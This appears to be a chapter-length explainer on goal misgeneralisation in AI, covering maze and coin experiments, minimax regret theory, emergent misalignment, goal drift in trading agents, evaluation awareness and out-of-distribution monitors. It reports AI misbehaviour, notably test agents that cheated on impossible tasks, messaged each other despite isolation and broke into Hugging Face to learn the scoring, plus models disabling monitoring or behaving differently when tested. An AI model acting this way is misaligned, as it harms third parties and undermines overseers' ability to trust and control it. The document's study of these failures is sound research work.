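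The 2% of levels with a randomly placed coin provide a very weak training signal. In the experiments by Armstrong and colleagues, a crude policy of moving right hit a randomly placed coin by accident in about 55% of levels. At that rate, an agent that ignored the coin would miss it in about 45% of the randomised levels, or 0.9% of all training levels. Losing less than 1% of the reward was apparently enough to change what most agents pursued.

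The maze results were less encouraging. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner of the maze, and increased the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. One likely reason is that a mouse that heads for the corner and then looks around loses little when the cheese is always nearby. Agents may therefore learn the goal better from a few training situations where it is far from the proxy than from many where the two are close, though comparing two different games can't establish this.

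Shah and colleagues varied the length of training episodes instead of the layout. In their game with apples, monsters and shields, they trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, then observed each agent for 100 episodes of 200 steps. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once they are gone. Monsters were almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent trained on short episodes could do well whether it valued shields only as protection or always preferred them to apples.

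The agent trained on 25 steps fell between those extremes. It collected more shields and fewer apples than the agent trained on 200 steps, but it didn't ignore apples. The agent trained on 100 steps had seen boards without monsters, and it behaved almost identically to the one trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields at about the rate of an agent moving at random, which suggests they were no longer seeking shields.

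The short episodes contained some evidence for the intended goal, since the agent gained reward for apples and never for shields. But an agent that always preferred shields lost too little reward in training for the preference to disappear.

### How rare is too rare?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turned this observation into a theory. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly can lose more than C in true reward on a C-distinguishing level but loses none on a non-distinguishing one. In a *proxy-distinguishing shift*, C-distinguishing levels make up a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels, and all other levels are non-distinguishing.

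Let V(π; Λ) be the average return of policy π on levels drawn from the distribution Λ, on a scale from 0 to 1. Standard training tries to maximise V(π; Λ_train), but it rarely finds the exact maximum. The theory therefore assumes that training may return any policy within a tolerance ε of the best. The first theorem states that if α ≤ ε, one of these acceptable policies satisfies

V(π; Λ_deploy) < max V(·; Λ_deploy) − βC

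and is also optimal for the proxy in deployment. In words, if distinguishing levels are rare enough, training can accept a policy that competently pursues the wrong goal.

The proof constructs such a policy by having it pursue the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels. On distinguishing levels it can lose at most 1, the whole return, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment it loses more than C on a share β of levels.

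The second theorem concerns a different training objective, based on *regret*. A policy's regret on a level θ is how far it falls short of the best policy for that level:

G(π; θ) = max V(·; θ) − V(π; θ)

In *minimax regret* training, an adversary picks the levels on which the current policy has the most regret, and the policy learns to reduce that maximum. The theorem states that if π comes within ε of the smallest achievable maximum regret, then

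V(π; Λ_deploy) ≥ max V(·; Λ_deploy) − ε

for any deployment mix of levels in the adversary's range. The proof assumes that the policy can observe the whole level. A single policy could then be optimal on every level, so the smallest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has an average regret of at most ε on any mix, including the one in deployment.

Suppose that 1% of training levels and all deployment levels are distinguishing, the tolerance is 0.02, and C is 0.9. A policy that pursues the proxy loses at most 0.01 on average in standard training, which is within the tolerance, but it loses more than 0.9 of the return in deployment. Under minimax regret, the adversary can make every training level a distinguishing one. The policy's regret then exceeds 0.9, which is above the tolerance, so the policy is ruled out. Any policy that stays within the tolerance under minimax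 regret loses at most 0.02 in deployment.

Raising the share of distinguishing levels in the training mix helps standard training only gradually. When these levels make up about 2.2% of the mix, a policy that loses more than 0.9 on every one of them loses more than 0.02 in training, so training rejects it. But a policy could pursue the proxy on only some of these levels. If 10% of training levels are distinguishing and the policy pursues the proxy on a fifth of them, it loses at most 0.02 in training, so training does not reject it. If it also pursues the proxy on a fifth of the deployment levels, it could lose more than 0.18 there.

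The first theorem shows that standard training may return a bad policy, but not that it will. Which acceptable policy training finds depends on what the network learns most easily. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to adopt proxies that rely on simpler features than the intended objective does, or that agents achieve more often. For example, agents pick up keys more often than they open chests.

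The second theorem gives a weaker guarantee if the agent can't see everything that matters. In a maze with cheese behind one of two identical doors and time to open only one, even the best policy has an average regret of 0.5 if each door is equally likely to be the right one. Reducing regret below 0.5 on other levels then doesn't improve the minimax objective. If the agent could in principle solve every deployment level, the guaranteed limit on its loss rises from 0.02 to 0.52. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refinement of the minimax rule could fix this.

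An adversary that picks the levels with the lowest return can be worse than one that picks the levels with the highest regret, because it may choose mazes with no route to the cheese. Every policy scores zero on those mazes, so the agent learns nothing. Regret is also zero there, so an adversary that maximizes regret gains nothing by choosing them.

### How much variety each training method needed

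Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three small grid games. In the first, the cheese was in the top left corner in most training levels. In the second, it was usually on a dish, so the dish was the proxy. The third was a version of Keys and Chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested every agent on distinguishing levels.

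The standard method was *domain randomization*, which draws training levels from a fixed mix. In the corner game and in Keys and Chests, its agents pursued the proxy until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, about 1% was enough to prevent this. Perhaps agents were less likely to learn to pursue the dish because the mouse had to look for it, just as it had to look for the cheese, whereas the corner never moved. Together with the 2% in CoinRun, these results show that the share of distinguishing levels needed varies between games.

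The researchers compared this with two regret-based methods. The first, robust prioritized level replay, draws levels from the same mix but stores those with the highest regret and trains the agent on them. The second, ACCEL, also edits the stored levels to make similar ones. Both methods use the best achievable return on a level. The researchers either calculated this exactly with a route-finding algorithm or estimated it as the best return any version of the agent had achieved on that level during training.

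In the corner game, every regret-based method produced agents that sought the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some methods did so at smaller shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three games at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. Level replay with estimated regret was the least robust regret-based method overall. In most cases, the adversaries selected distinguishing levels much more often than the original mix did, as the theory predicts.

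Improvement was also gradual within the corner game. On levels with the same walls but different cheese positions, agents trained on more distinguishing levels or with a better method reached the cheese in a larger part of the maze. The map for each setting shows one trained agent, so its details may partly reflect chance.

The main exception was Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. The distinguishing levels had only three chests, so the agent seldom achieved a high return there by chance. The best recorded return was therefore too low, which made the estimated regret too small, so the adversary overlooked the levels the agent most needed.

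One limit of these methods is that they assume training can reach distinguishing levels. Level replay can't select a level that the original mix never produces, and the edits in the main ACCEL experiments couldn't turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. Further experiments used an editor built to make that change by moving the cheese out of the corner. Its edits prevented the failure even when the original mix contained no distinguishing levels.

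The other assumption is that the reward remains correct in those unusual levels. Suppose the warehouse team's reward comes from a sensor fixed to the floor of the north-east corner. If the bin were moved, the robot would still be rewarded for going to the corner, and a regret-seeking adversary would reinforce the mistake. The fault would then lie in the reward specification.

### Goals from an earlier stage of training

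The agents in these experiments trained on one mix of levels throughout. Brown and Young asked what happens when training has stages, as it does for language models. They studied preferences in 108 agents, most of which trained on two goals in turn. They trained another 190 agents, whose mazes could also contain an unrewarded object, and tested all 298 on the same 276 pairs of objects.

The agents' preference scores predicted 89.73% of held-out choices, excluding near-ties, so their preferences were consistent enough to compare with their training. The agents generally preferred shape over colour, but this depended on the particular shape and colour. An agent trained on a red cross mainly preferred crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly preferred red objects. Black had the least influence, possibly because the maze walls were also black.

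Agents often kept their early goals through later training. An agent that first learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, though neither feature had helped it in the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and the new feature less than it otherwise would have. In that case, reversing the order could change the final preferences considerably.

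To predict these effects from an agent's training history, Brown and Young developed a method they call *latent policy gradients*. It simulates training with a few hidden numbers instead of the network's 4.8 million parameters. In its simplest form, each colour and shape has a value, and an object's value v is the sum of the two. If the object is alone in a maze, the predicted chance that the agent reaches it is

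eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ)

Training on an object raises the values of its features until their sum reaches a target. The values rise more for features that the network learns easily.

For example, suppose every value starts at 0, the target is 2, and shapes learn three times as fast as colours. Training on a red cross raises the value of the cross shape to 1.5 and the value of red to 0.5. If the next goal is a red ring, it already has a value of 0.5 because it is red, so training adds only 1.5, of which 1.125 goes to the ring shape and 0.375 to red. The table compares the results of four training histories.

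| Training | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Red ring only | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.875 | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 0.875 | 1.125 | 1.5 |

In the third row, the cross keeps its value although the second stage never rewarded it. Red has a higher value than after either stage alone, and the ring has a lower value than it would have had without the first stage. Reversing the stages swaps the values of the two shapes. An agent should choose a blue cross over a blue ring about 59% of the time if it trained on the cross first, and about 41% of the time if it trained on the cross second. If the second goal were a blue ring, it would share no feature with the first, and the order wouldn't matter. Brown and Young's agents showed the same pattern.

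The full method also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. It describes an object by a list φ with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the others. The hidden numbers form a list w, and a table of numbers S determines how they affect each feature, so that v = φ·Sw. If training on an object runs until v reaches the target 1/τ, the hidden numbers change to

w + [(1/τ − v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] · Sᵀφ

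Here τ represents how imperfectly agents pursue their goals. Brown and Young fitted S, τ and a common starting value, 57 numbers in all, to all the agents' choices. In the fitted model, the learning strength was 8.9 for a cross, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for a diamond and 1.6 for black. This order matches what two of the agents learned, "cross" from a red cross and "red" from a red diamond.

Error here is KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies exactly. The method's average error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for predicting that every outcome was equally likely. Fitting values directly to each agent's observed choices, while still adding them up over features, gave 0.125. Using only the agent's training history, the method therefore achieved about 89% of the improvement that direct fitting made over the equal-likelihood prediction.

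The method also worked on agents it had not been fitted to. When Brown and Young held out a quarter of the training histories, its error on those histories was 0.153. Fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it had an error of 0.185 on agents with two stages, about half the error from assuming equal chances.

Ignoring the first stage raised the error on the full data to 0.204, which is good evidence that earlier goals matter. Ignoring only the order of the stages raised it to just 0.153. So order can matter a lot for particular pairs of goals but explain little of the variation across all agents. The method may also not fully capture order effects.

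These results come from one type of network, one training algorithm and at most two stages. The preference for shape probably doesn't hold everywhere, since the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained usually preferred the yellow gem to the red line. An evaluator would have to measure how strongly a new network learns each feature before using the method to predict its goals.

### Knowing which features to vary

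In the coin, cheese and shield experiments, the researchers knew which proxy they wanted to separate from the goal. After a failure, the remedy can also be fairly obvious. For example, after an agent followed a misleading partner, its developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners. Shah and colleagues consider it much harder to anticipate all the relevant kinds of variety before deployment, because many features of the world stay constant during training.

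Minimax regret removes part of this difficulty. The adversary searches for any level where the agent does badly compared with the best policy, so it doesn't have to be given the proxy. But it can search only the levels that the simulator can produce. Latent policy gradients have a similar limit, because Brown and Young had to supply the list of colours and shapes, which they could do only because they had drawn the objects themselves.

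Suppose the warehouse simulator can put the bin anywhere, but always hangs a lamp above it. A robot that heads for the lamp delivers every parcel in every layout, so an adversary searching for layouts where the robot has regret would find none. Moving the bin in 10% of runs, or in all of them, would not help. The team would have to think of the lamp and change the simulator so that it can place the lamp away from the bin.

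## Objective failures in language models

The warehouse team could diagnose its robot because it had run the training and knew where the bin had stood and what had earned reward. Someone diagnosing a language model usually lacks this knowledge because the training data are mostly secret. A bad answer may also come from a habit that one stage of training taught and a later stage failed to remove, or from faulty feedback, since human raters supply part of the feedback and sometimes prefer the wrong answer.

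Researchers have partly avoided these problems by building cases in which they control at least some of what the model learns from.

### "What's 6?"

Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten example dialogues. In each, a user wants the value of an expression such as x + y − 3, and the computer asks for the value of each unknown before answering. Every example had exactly two unknowns. They then tested the model on expressions with zero to three unknowns.

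Gopher generalised correctly to expressions with one or three unknown variables, but it also asked a question when there were none. The prompt included an instruction to give the value when all the variables were known. When told to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher replied "What's 6?" and gave the correct total of 8 after the user answered.

Shah and colleagues describe the learned goal as asking at least one question and then computing the answer. In all ten examples, this goal led to the same behaviour as the intended one, just as the corner and the bin did for the robot. Gopher could still do the arithmetic, so this doesn't look like a capability failure. Nor was Gopher copying the form of the examples, because then it would have asked two questions every time.

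The case is unusually easy to diagnose because the ten examples serve as the training data, and anyone can read them. An evaluator could also add one example with no unknowns to the prompt. If the needless questions stopped, that would be good evidence that Gopher could already answer directly.

InstructGPT's answer about stealing from a grocery store is harder to diagnose because the relevant examples are the ratings people gave during fine-tuning. GPT-3, the model OpenAI fine-tuned to make InstructGPT, responded to the same prompt with a list of other questions, such as how to get away with murder. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have taught the model to answer, but it is unclear whether the model generalized from harmless requests or raters also rewarded answers to harmful ones.

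The ratings would settle this only if raters clearly favoured one kind of answer. If raters were evenly split on harmful requests, the feedback contained no clear objective for those requests, and it is hard to say what the model should have learned.

### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, removed this uncertainty by putting the competing behaviours into a model themselves. They took 375 multiple-choice questions and made two versions of each, identical except for the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". They then wrote two responses to each version. Responses that begin "I am Alice" answer correctly under label A and refuse under label B, while those that begin "I am Bob" do the opposite.

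The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small open model, on the resulting 1,500 transcripts. The model then responded as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half, under either label. Next, they used reinforcement learning on 480 questions that all had label A, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name.

Accuracy on new questions with label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while accuracy on questions with label B fell from 0.40 to 0. The model responded as Alice almost every time. When the researchers trained it on label B instead, it mostly responded as Bob, and accuracy under label A fell sharply.

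The model could still answer the B questions. They were the same questions it saw under label A, where it got 63% right, close to the original Gemma's 65%. It scored zero under label B because it refused to answer. If it had forgotten the answers and guessed among the four options, it would have got about a quarter right.

Barzdukas and colleagues explain the result by treating the model as a mixture of fixed policies. If policy i has weight wᵢ, the probability of response y to prompt x is

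π(y|x) = Σᵢ wᵢ πᵢ(y|x)

Let rᵢ be the average reward of policy i on the training questions, and let r̄ = Σ wᵢrᵢ be the average for the whole mixture. The weights are proportional to e^ηᵢ, and training adjusts the numbers ηᵢ. Following the gradient of the average reward changes each ηᵢ at the rate

wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

Suppose Alice and Bob have equal weights, and on A questions Alice gets 0.6 and Bob gets 0. The average is 0.3, so Alice's weight η rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. This continues until Bob's weight is close to zero. The B questions don't enter the calculation, and accuracy on them falls only because Alice refuses to answer them.

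The experiment's most artificial feature is probably that the mixture contained no policy that answered under both labels, so training could only reinforce one of two bad policies. Suppose the mixture had also included Carol, a policy that always answers. On A questions, Carol would earn the same reward as Alice. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that when policies tie for the highest reward, the one that starts with more weight increases its lead. If Alice started at 50%, Carol at 30% and Bob at 20%, the average reward would be 0.48, and η would rise at a rate of 0.06 for Alice and 0.036 for Carol. Alice's lead would keep growing as Bob's share shrank, even though Carol is the policy the developers want.

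A second version of the experiment used years as labels. Its three policies answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. After fine-tuning, the model mostly followed the 2024 policy. Training on 2025 questions shifted it to the 2025 policy 81% of the time, and further training on 2026 questions shifted it to the 2026 policy 96% of the time. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout, but this result was built into the experiment because no policy in the mixture answered them.

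Scoring accuracy at temperature zero also affects the first set of figures, including the starting value of 0.40. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and at temperature zero the software always picks the most probable one. If "Alice" has a probability of 51%, the model responds as Alice every time, so small imbalances have large effects. That is why accuracy under label A didn't double when Alice's share did. In preliminary runs at temperature 1, where the software samples words according to their probabilities, accuracy did double, from 0.30 to 0.60.

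Refusing is also weak evidence of a goal, since it takes no skill. In a more convincing variant, the unhelpful policy gave the letter after the correct one instead of refusing, so A became B and D became A. A model can do this reliably only if it knows the right answer. The main pattern appeared in this variant too, and in three other models with up to 27 billion parameters. Barzdukas and colleagues call their results existence proofs and don't claim that natural failures work the same way. They relaxed the artificial features one at a time but found it hard to relax them all together.

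### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can start behaving badly in general. They called this *emergent misalignment*. For example, a model trained to write insecure code might endorse harmful ideologies or give manipulative advice when asked about unrelated topics. They returned to the subject in 2026, and other researchers have reproduced the effect with different data.

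Their test consists of eight open-ended questions. In the version used in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), another language model scores each answer for alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30% for alignment and above 50% for coherence. The coherence threshold helps identify objective failures by excluding garbled answers, which would suggest lost capability.

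Tagade and colleagues combined this test with a measure of truthfulness and two scenarios in which the model could disable monitoring or frame a colleague. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on unpopular aesthetic preferences raised its average misalignment from 0.03 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar change in Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B. Fine-tuning on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

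For comparison, Tagade and colleagues fine-tuned the misaligned GPT-4.1 a second time, on 2,000 harmless examples. Correct medical advice, correct financial advice and general-knowledge questions each reduced its average misalignment to between 0.05 and 0.08. General-knowledge questions don't teach a model to leave monitoring switched on, so the model had probably retained its earlier behaviour through the first fine-tuning but stopped showing it. This result nearly meets Shah and colleagues' tuning condition.

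In another comparison, the bad data stayed the same but came with an instruction telling the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant. The model was then less misaligned under the ordinary prompt. An example's context, as well as its content, apparently affected what the model learned from it.

Emergent misalignment is less clearly an objective failure. If developers train a model to write insecure code, the training behaviour is itself bad, and a model that later misbehaves has partly done what it was trained to do. However, the training data covered only code, and "write insecure code" and "be a harmful assistant" would both fit it, so the training was underspecified. The aesthetic preferences fit the definition better, because an unpopular taste in art does no harm, yet GPT-4.1 became much more misaligned after learning one.

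The definition also requires that the model competently pursue some other goal, and the evidence for this is mixed. Tagade and colleagues asked each fine-tuned model "Who are you?" 100 times. Most gave many different answers and often failed to name their real developer. Most also became unable to distinguish their own writing from another model's. Tagade and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had destabilised the models' usual character without giving them a coherent new one. But they also cite Wang and colleagues, who found that a single "toxic persona" direction in a model's internal activity strongly controls the effect.

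Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment was broad but uneven across questions. A model's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning partly predicted how aligned its answer would be afterwards. This suggests that the misalignment depends on the original model's tendencies as well as the new data. Emergent misalignment is therefore a failure of generalisation in models that remain coherent, but the evidence does not establish that they are pursuing a wrong goal.

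### Goal drift over long tasks

Evaluators can also avoid the problem of hidden training data by stating the goal in the prompt. They then know what the model should pursue and can see whether it keeps doing so over a long task.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated investment fund as agents. The instructions set one goal, such as minimising carbon emissions, and the available stocks forced a choice between that goal and profit. The agents then received news and emails that pushed them towards the other goal without ever telling them to switch. A drift score measured how much less of its budget an agent invested according to its instructions under this pressure than without it. An agent that invested 80% of its budget correctly without pressure and 60% with it would score 0.2.

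All four models drifted when the prompt only stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly.

In a harder version, the agents had instructions to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell a few it had bought earlier.

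Arike and colleagues suspected that agents were continuing patterns from their own earlier actions. To test this, they replaced those actions with meaningless strings, and drift scores rose as the number of strings increased. But an agent that copies meaningless strings can't operate the trading tools and would get the maximum drift score. The measure would then count a capability failure as goal drift. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

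In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Several models, including Qwen3-235B, continued the older model's drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests.

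Some of the models that drifted had recognised the right goal. In one test they put new money into profitable stocks but kept the low-emission stocks that GPT-4o mini had bought. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt required agents to use the whole budget, and the same models had shown they could recover fully in other settings. With a less explicit prompt, GPT-5-mini also made incomplete changes, but it followed the goal consistently once the prompt mentioned existing holdings, so its earlier failure looks more like a misread task than a wrong goal.

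How well a model generally obeyed the system prompt, the operator's instructions, did not predict how well it resisted drift. Qwen3-235B drifted easily, even though it usually followed the system prompt when a user directly contradicted it. The Gemini 2.5 Flash models mostly followed the user in such conflicts. The setting also mattered. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put patients in order, most models recovered after taking over from a drifting agent under pressure. Both studies used simple choices between two goals, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

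### Models that can tell tests from use

All of these experiments assume that a model behaves in tests much as it does in ordinary use. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use, weakens that assumption. The two are different distributions, and a model that can distinguish them may have learned a different behaviour for each, as the model in the Alice and Bob experiment did for its two labels.

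A short calculation shows how much this could distort a result. Suppose a model treats a share t of tests as tests, and mistakes a share u of ordinary uses for tests. It misbehaves at a rate m₁ when it takes a situation for a test and at a rate m₂ when it doesn't. The rate of misbehaviour in use then exceeds the rate in testing by

(t − u)(m₂ − m₁)

Suppose a language model misbehaves 1% of the time when it believes it is being tested and 10% of the time when it believes it is in real use. If it believes it is being tested in 80% of tests and 20% of real uses, testers will measure a misbehavior rate of 2.8%, but the rate in use will be 8.2%. The two rates will be the same if the model can't tell tests from use, or if its belief doesn't affect how often it misbehaves.

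The test can also overestimate the problem. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model might behave badly in a simulation because it detects that its actions there have no consequences. In that case, m₁ is larger than m₂.

There is good evidence that models can distinguish tests from real use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this has become more common, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on the internal activity of six models and found that the probes could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7, meaning the probe ranked a random test prompt above a random ordinary one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites a study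 in which leading models classified transcripts as tests or real use better than chance but less well than a simple human baseline.

Evidence that models act on the distinction is weaker. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who tested 25 models for a compliance gap, a difference in how often a model complies depending on whether it thinks it is being observed. The gap exceeded 1% in only five of them. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would.

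*Xeno-Interpretability* describes other experiments, on covert misbehaviour, in which explicit reasoning about being evaluated could reduce covert actions and removing that reasoning could increase them. So the size of the effect probably depends on the model and the behaviour being tested. An evaluator who finds no misbehaviour should check whether the model treated the situation as a test and, if possible, repeat the test with more realistic materials.

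### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an outside account of what the agents did, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its investigators read agents' transcripts and messages at OpenAI's offices over six days.

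The test asked each agent to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

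The agents organised complex work over several days, so this was not a capability failure. It is harder to tell whether they had misread the task, learned from a flawed reward, or learned the wrong goal.

Misreading the task is a poor explanation for most of what the agents did. The instructions clearly limited them to the intended method, and they discussed that limit at length. In their reasoning, they also recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. However, they mistakenly thought a scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had succeeded; OpenAI had not included such a check. They may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions. A researcher told METR that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases.

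The test's scoring was flawed because it would have accepted a result an agent obtained by cheating. But the agents didn't know this, and a flaw in one test doesn't explain how they came to act this way. Whether earlier training had rewarded similar cheating matters more. If it had, the behaviour would be closer to specification gaming. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI removed some details about the main model's training from the report.

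The agents' persistence is evidence for a wrong goal, such as getting a passing score by any means. But some of their actions don't fit that goal. Agents sometimes ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would give other agents useful information. METR reports that they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Many of the agents that took such risks had little time left or thought they had already spoiled their attempt, so they may have had little to lose.

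It is also uncertain how far these agents were out of distribution. OpenAI says agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. If the main model had met similar situations in training, it may have been continuing a habit from there, in which case the incident would not be an objective failure in the strict sense.

METR's investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 long transcripts, and they warn that these agents made mistakes and may have judged the behaviour too leniently. The investigators also couldn't vary the task to see what changed, because OpenAI had deactivated the internal model behind about 95% of the agents they studied.

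According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be allowed to run the models involved in such incidents and analyse their training data. The data could show whether training had rewarded cheating. Investigators with access to the model could also rerun an impossible task and offer full credit for reporting that it is impossible. An agent whose only goal was a passing score should then report this and stop, while one whose goal was to help other agents might continue.

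## Detecting failures in operation

Once the warehouse robot is at work, the team can't run 200 controlled trials before every delivery, but it can attach a monitor. A monitor is software that watches the robot and raises an alarm when something seems wrong. Depending on its design, it may check whether the input is unusual, whether the output is wrong, or whether the system is pursuing the wrong goal. The table shows how the results of these checks can differ.

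| Situation | Unusual input? | Wrong output? | Wrong goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot that seeks the bin delivers to it under new coloured lamps | Yes | No | No |
| A robot that seeks the bin drops a parcel in a familiar aisle | No | Yes | No |
| A robot that seeks the corner goes there after the bin has moved | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robot that seeks the corner goes there while the bin still stands in it | No | No | Yes |

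In the last row, the robot has the wrong goal, but its camera pictures and deliveries look as they should. A monitor that checks only inputs and outputs has nothing to detect until somebody moves the bin.

### Scoring how unusual an input is

An out-of-distribution detector scores how unlike the training data an input is, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Most detectors for classifiers reuse numbers that the classifier already computes. For an input x, a classifier calculates a number f_c(x), called a logit, for each class c, and then turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

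p(c|x) = exp(f_c(x)) / Σₖ exp(f_k(x))

The *maximum softmax probability* is the highest of these probabilities, and a low value counts as unusual. The *energy score*, which Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, list among the standard methods, skips the conversion to probabilities:

energy(x) = −log Σ_c exp(f_c(x))

An input with higher energy counts as more unusual. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives one picture the logits 8, 4 and 4, and another the logits 4, 0 and 0. The maximum softmax probability is 96% for both, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The energy is −8.0 for the first picture and −4.0 for the second, so the second counts as more unusual only under the energy score.

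Other detectors measure distance in feature space. Let φ(x) be the features that feed the classifier's last layer, μ_c their average over the training examples of class c, and C their covariance matrix, which records how widely the features vary and how they vary together. The squared *Mahalanobis distance* to the nearest class is

min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

When the features vary independently, a feature 3 units from its average adds 9 to the result if its standard deviation is 1, but only 1 if its standard deviation is 3.

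Ensemble disagreement needs several models trained on the same task. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, apply it to M models that each predict the next state an agent will reach. If ŝₘ is the prediction of model m and s̄ is the average prediction, the score is

(1/M) Σₘ ‖ŝₘ − s̄‖²

If three models predict that a robot will be 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 metres along an aisle, the score is about 0.007. If they predict 0, 1 and 2 metres, it is about 0.67.

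### Detection rates and false alarms

Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance with two figures. For this task, the AUROC is the chance that a random shifted input scores as more unusual than a random ordinary one. To calculate the *false-positive rate at 95% detection*, or FPR95, the evaluator sets the threshold so that the detector correctly identifies 95% of the positive class, then measures the share of the other class misclassified as positive. The FPR95 depends on which class counts as positive.

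Papers differ on which class they treat as positive. *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark, and *DiffAug* (2023) treat ordinary inputs as positive. The benchmark's next version, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), treats shifted inputs as positive, as do Mittag and colleagues. Swapping the classes leaves the AUROC unchanged but can change the FPR95 substantially.

Suppose 90% of shifted inputs score higher than every ordinary input, while the scores of the other 10% have the same distribution as those of ordinary inputs. A detector that catches 95% of shifted inputs needs a threshold at the median ordinary score, so it also flags 50% of ordinary inputs. If it only has to accept 95% of ordinary inputs, the threshold can be much higher, and it misses only 9.5% of shifted inputs. Two papers could therefore report FPR95 values of 50% and 9.5% for the same detector, although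 its AUROC is 0.95 under both definitions.

Neither figure reflects how rare shifted inputs are in use. Suppose 1 input in 100 is shifted, and a detector flags 95% of shifted inputs and 20% of ordinary ones. Out of 10,000 inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 shifted ones and 1,980 of the 9,900 ordinary ones. Only 95 of its 2,075 alarms, or about 4.6%, are correct. For half of its alarms to be correct, it would have to flag fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs while still catching 95% of shifted ones.

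Measured rates can be worse than the 20% in this example. *AOE* (2026) reports OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark results for the maximum softmax probability. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the AUROC was 88% and the FPR95 was 48% on fairly similar images of new classes. If 1 input in 100 came from a new class, only about 2% of the alarms would be correct.

How much false alarms matter depends on the response to each alarm. A robot that slows down for a second can tolerate many false alarms, but a hospital that calls a specialist each time probably can't.

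### Novel inputs and wrong answers

People who use a classifier mostly want to know when its answer is wrong, and detecting novel inputs is an indirect way to find out. Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 photographs: 900 ordinary ones, 80 foggy ones of familiar classes and 20 of unfamiliar classes. It misclassifies 45 of the ordinary photographs, 32 of the foggy ones and all 20 of the unfamiliar classes, for a total of 97 errors.

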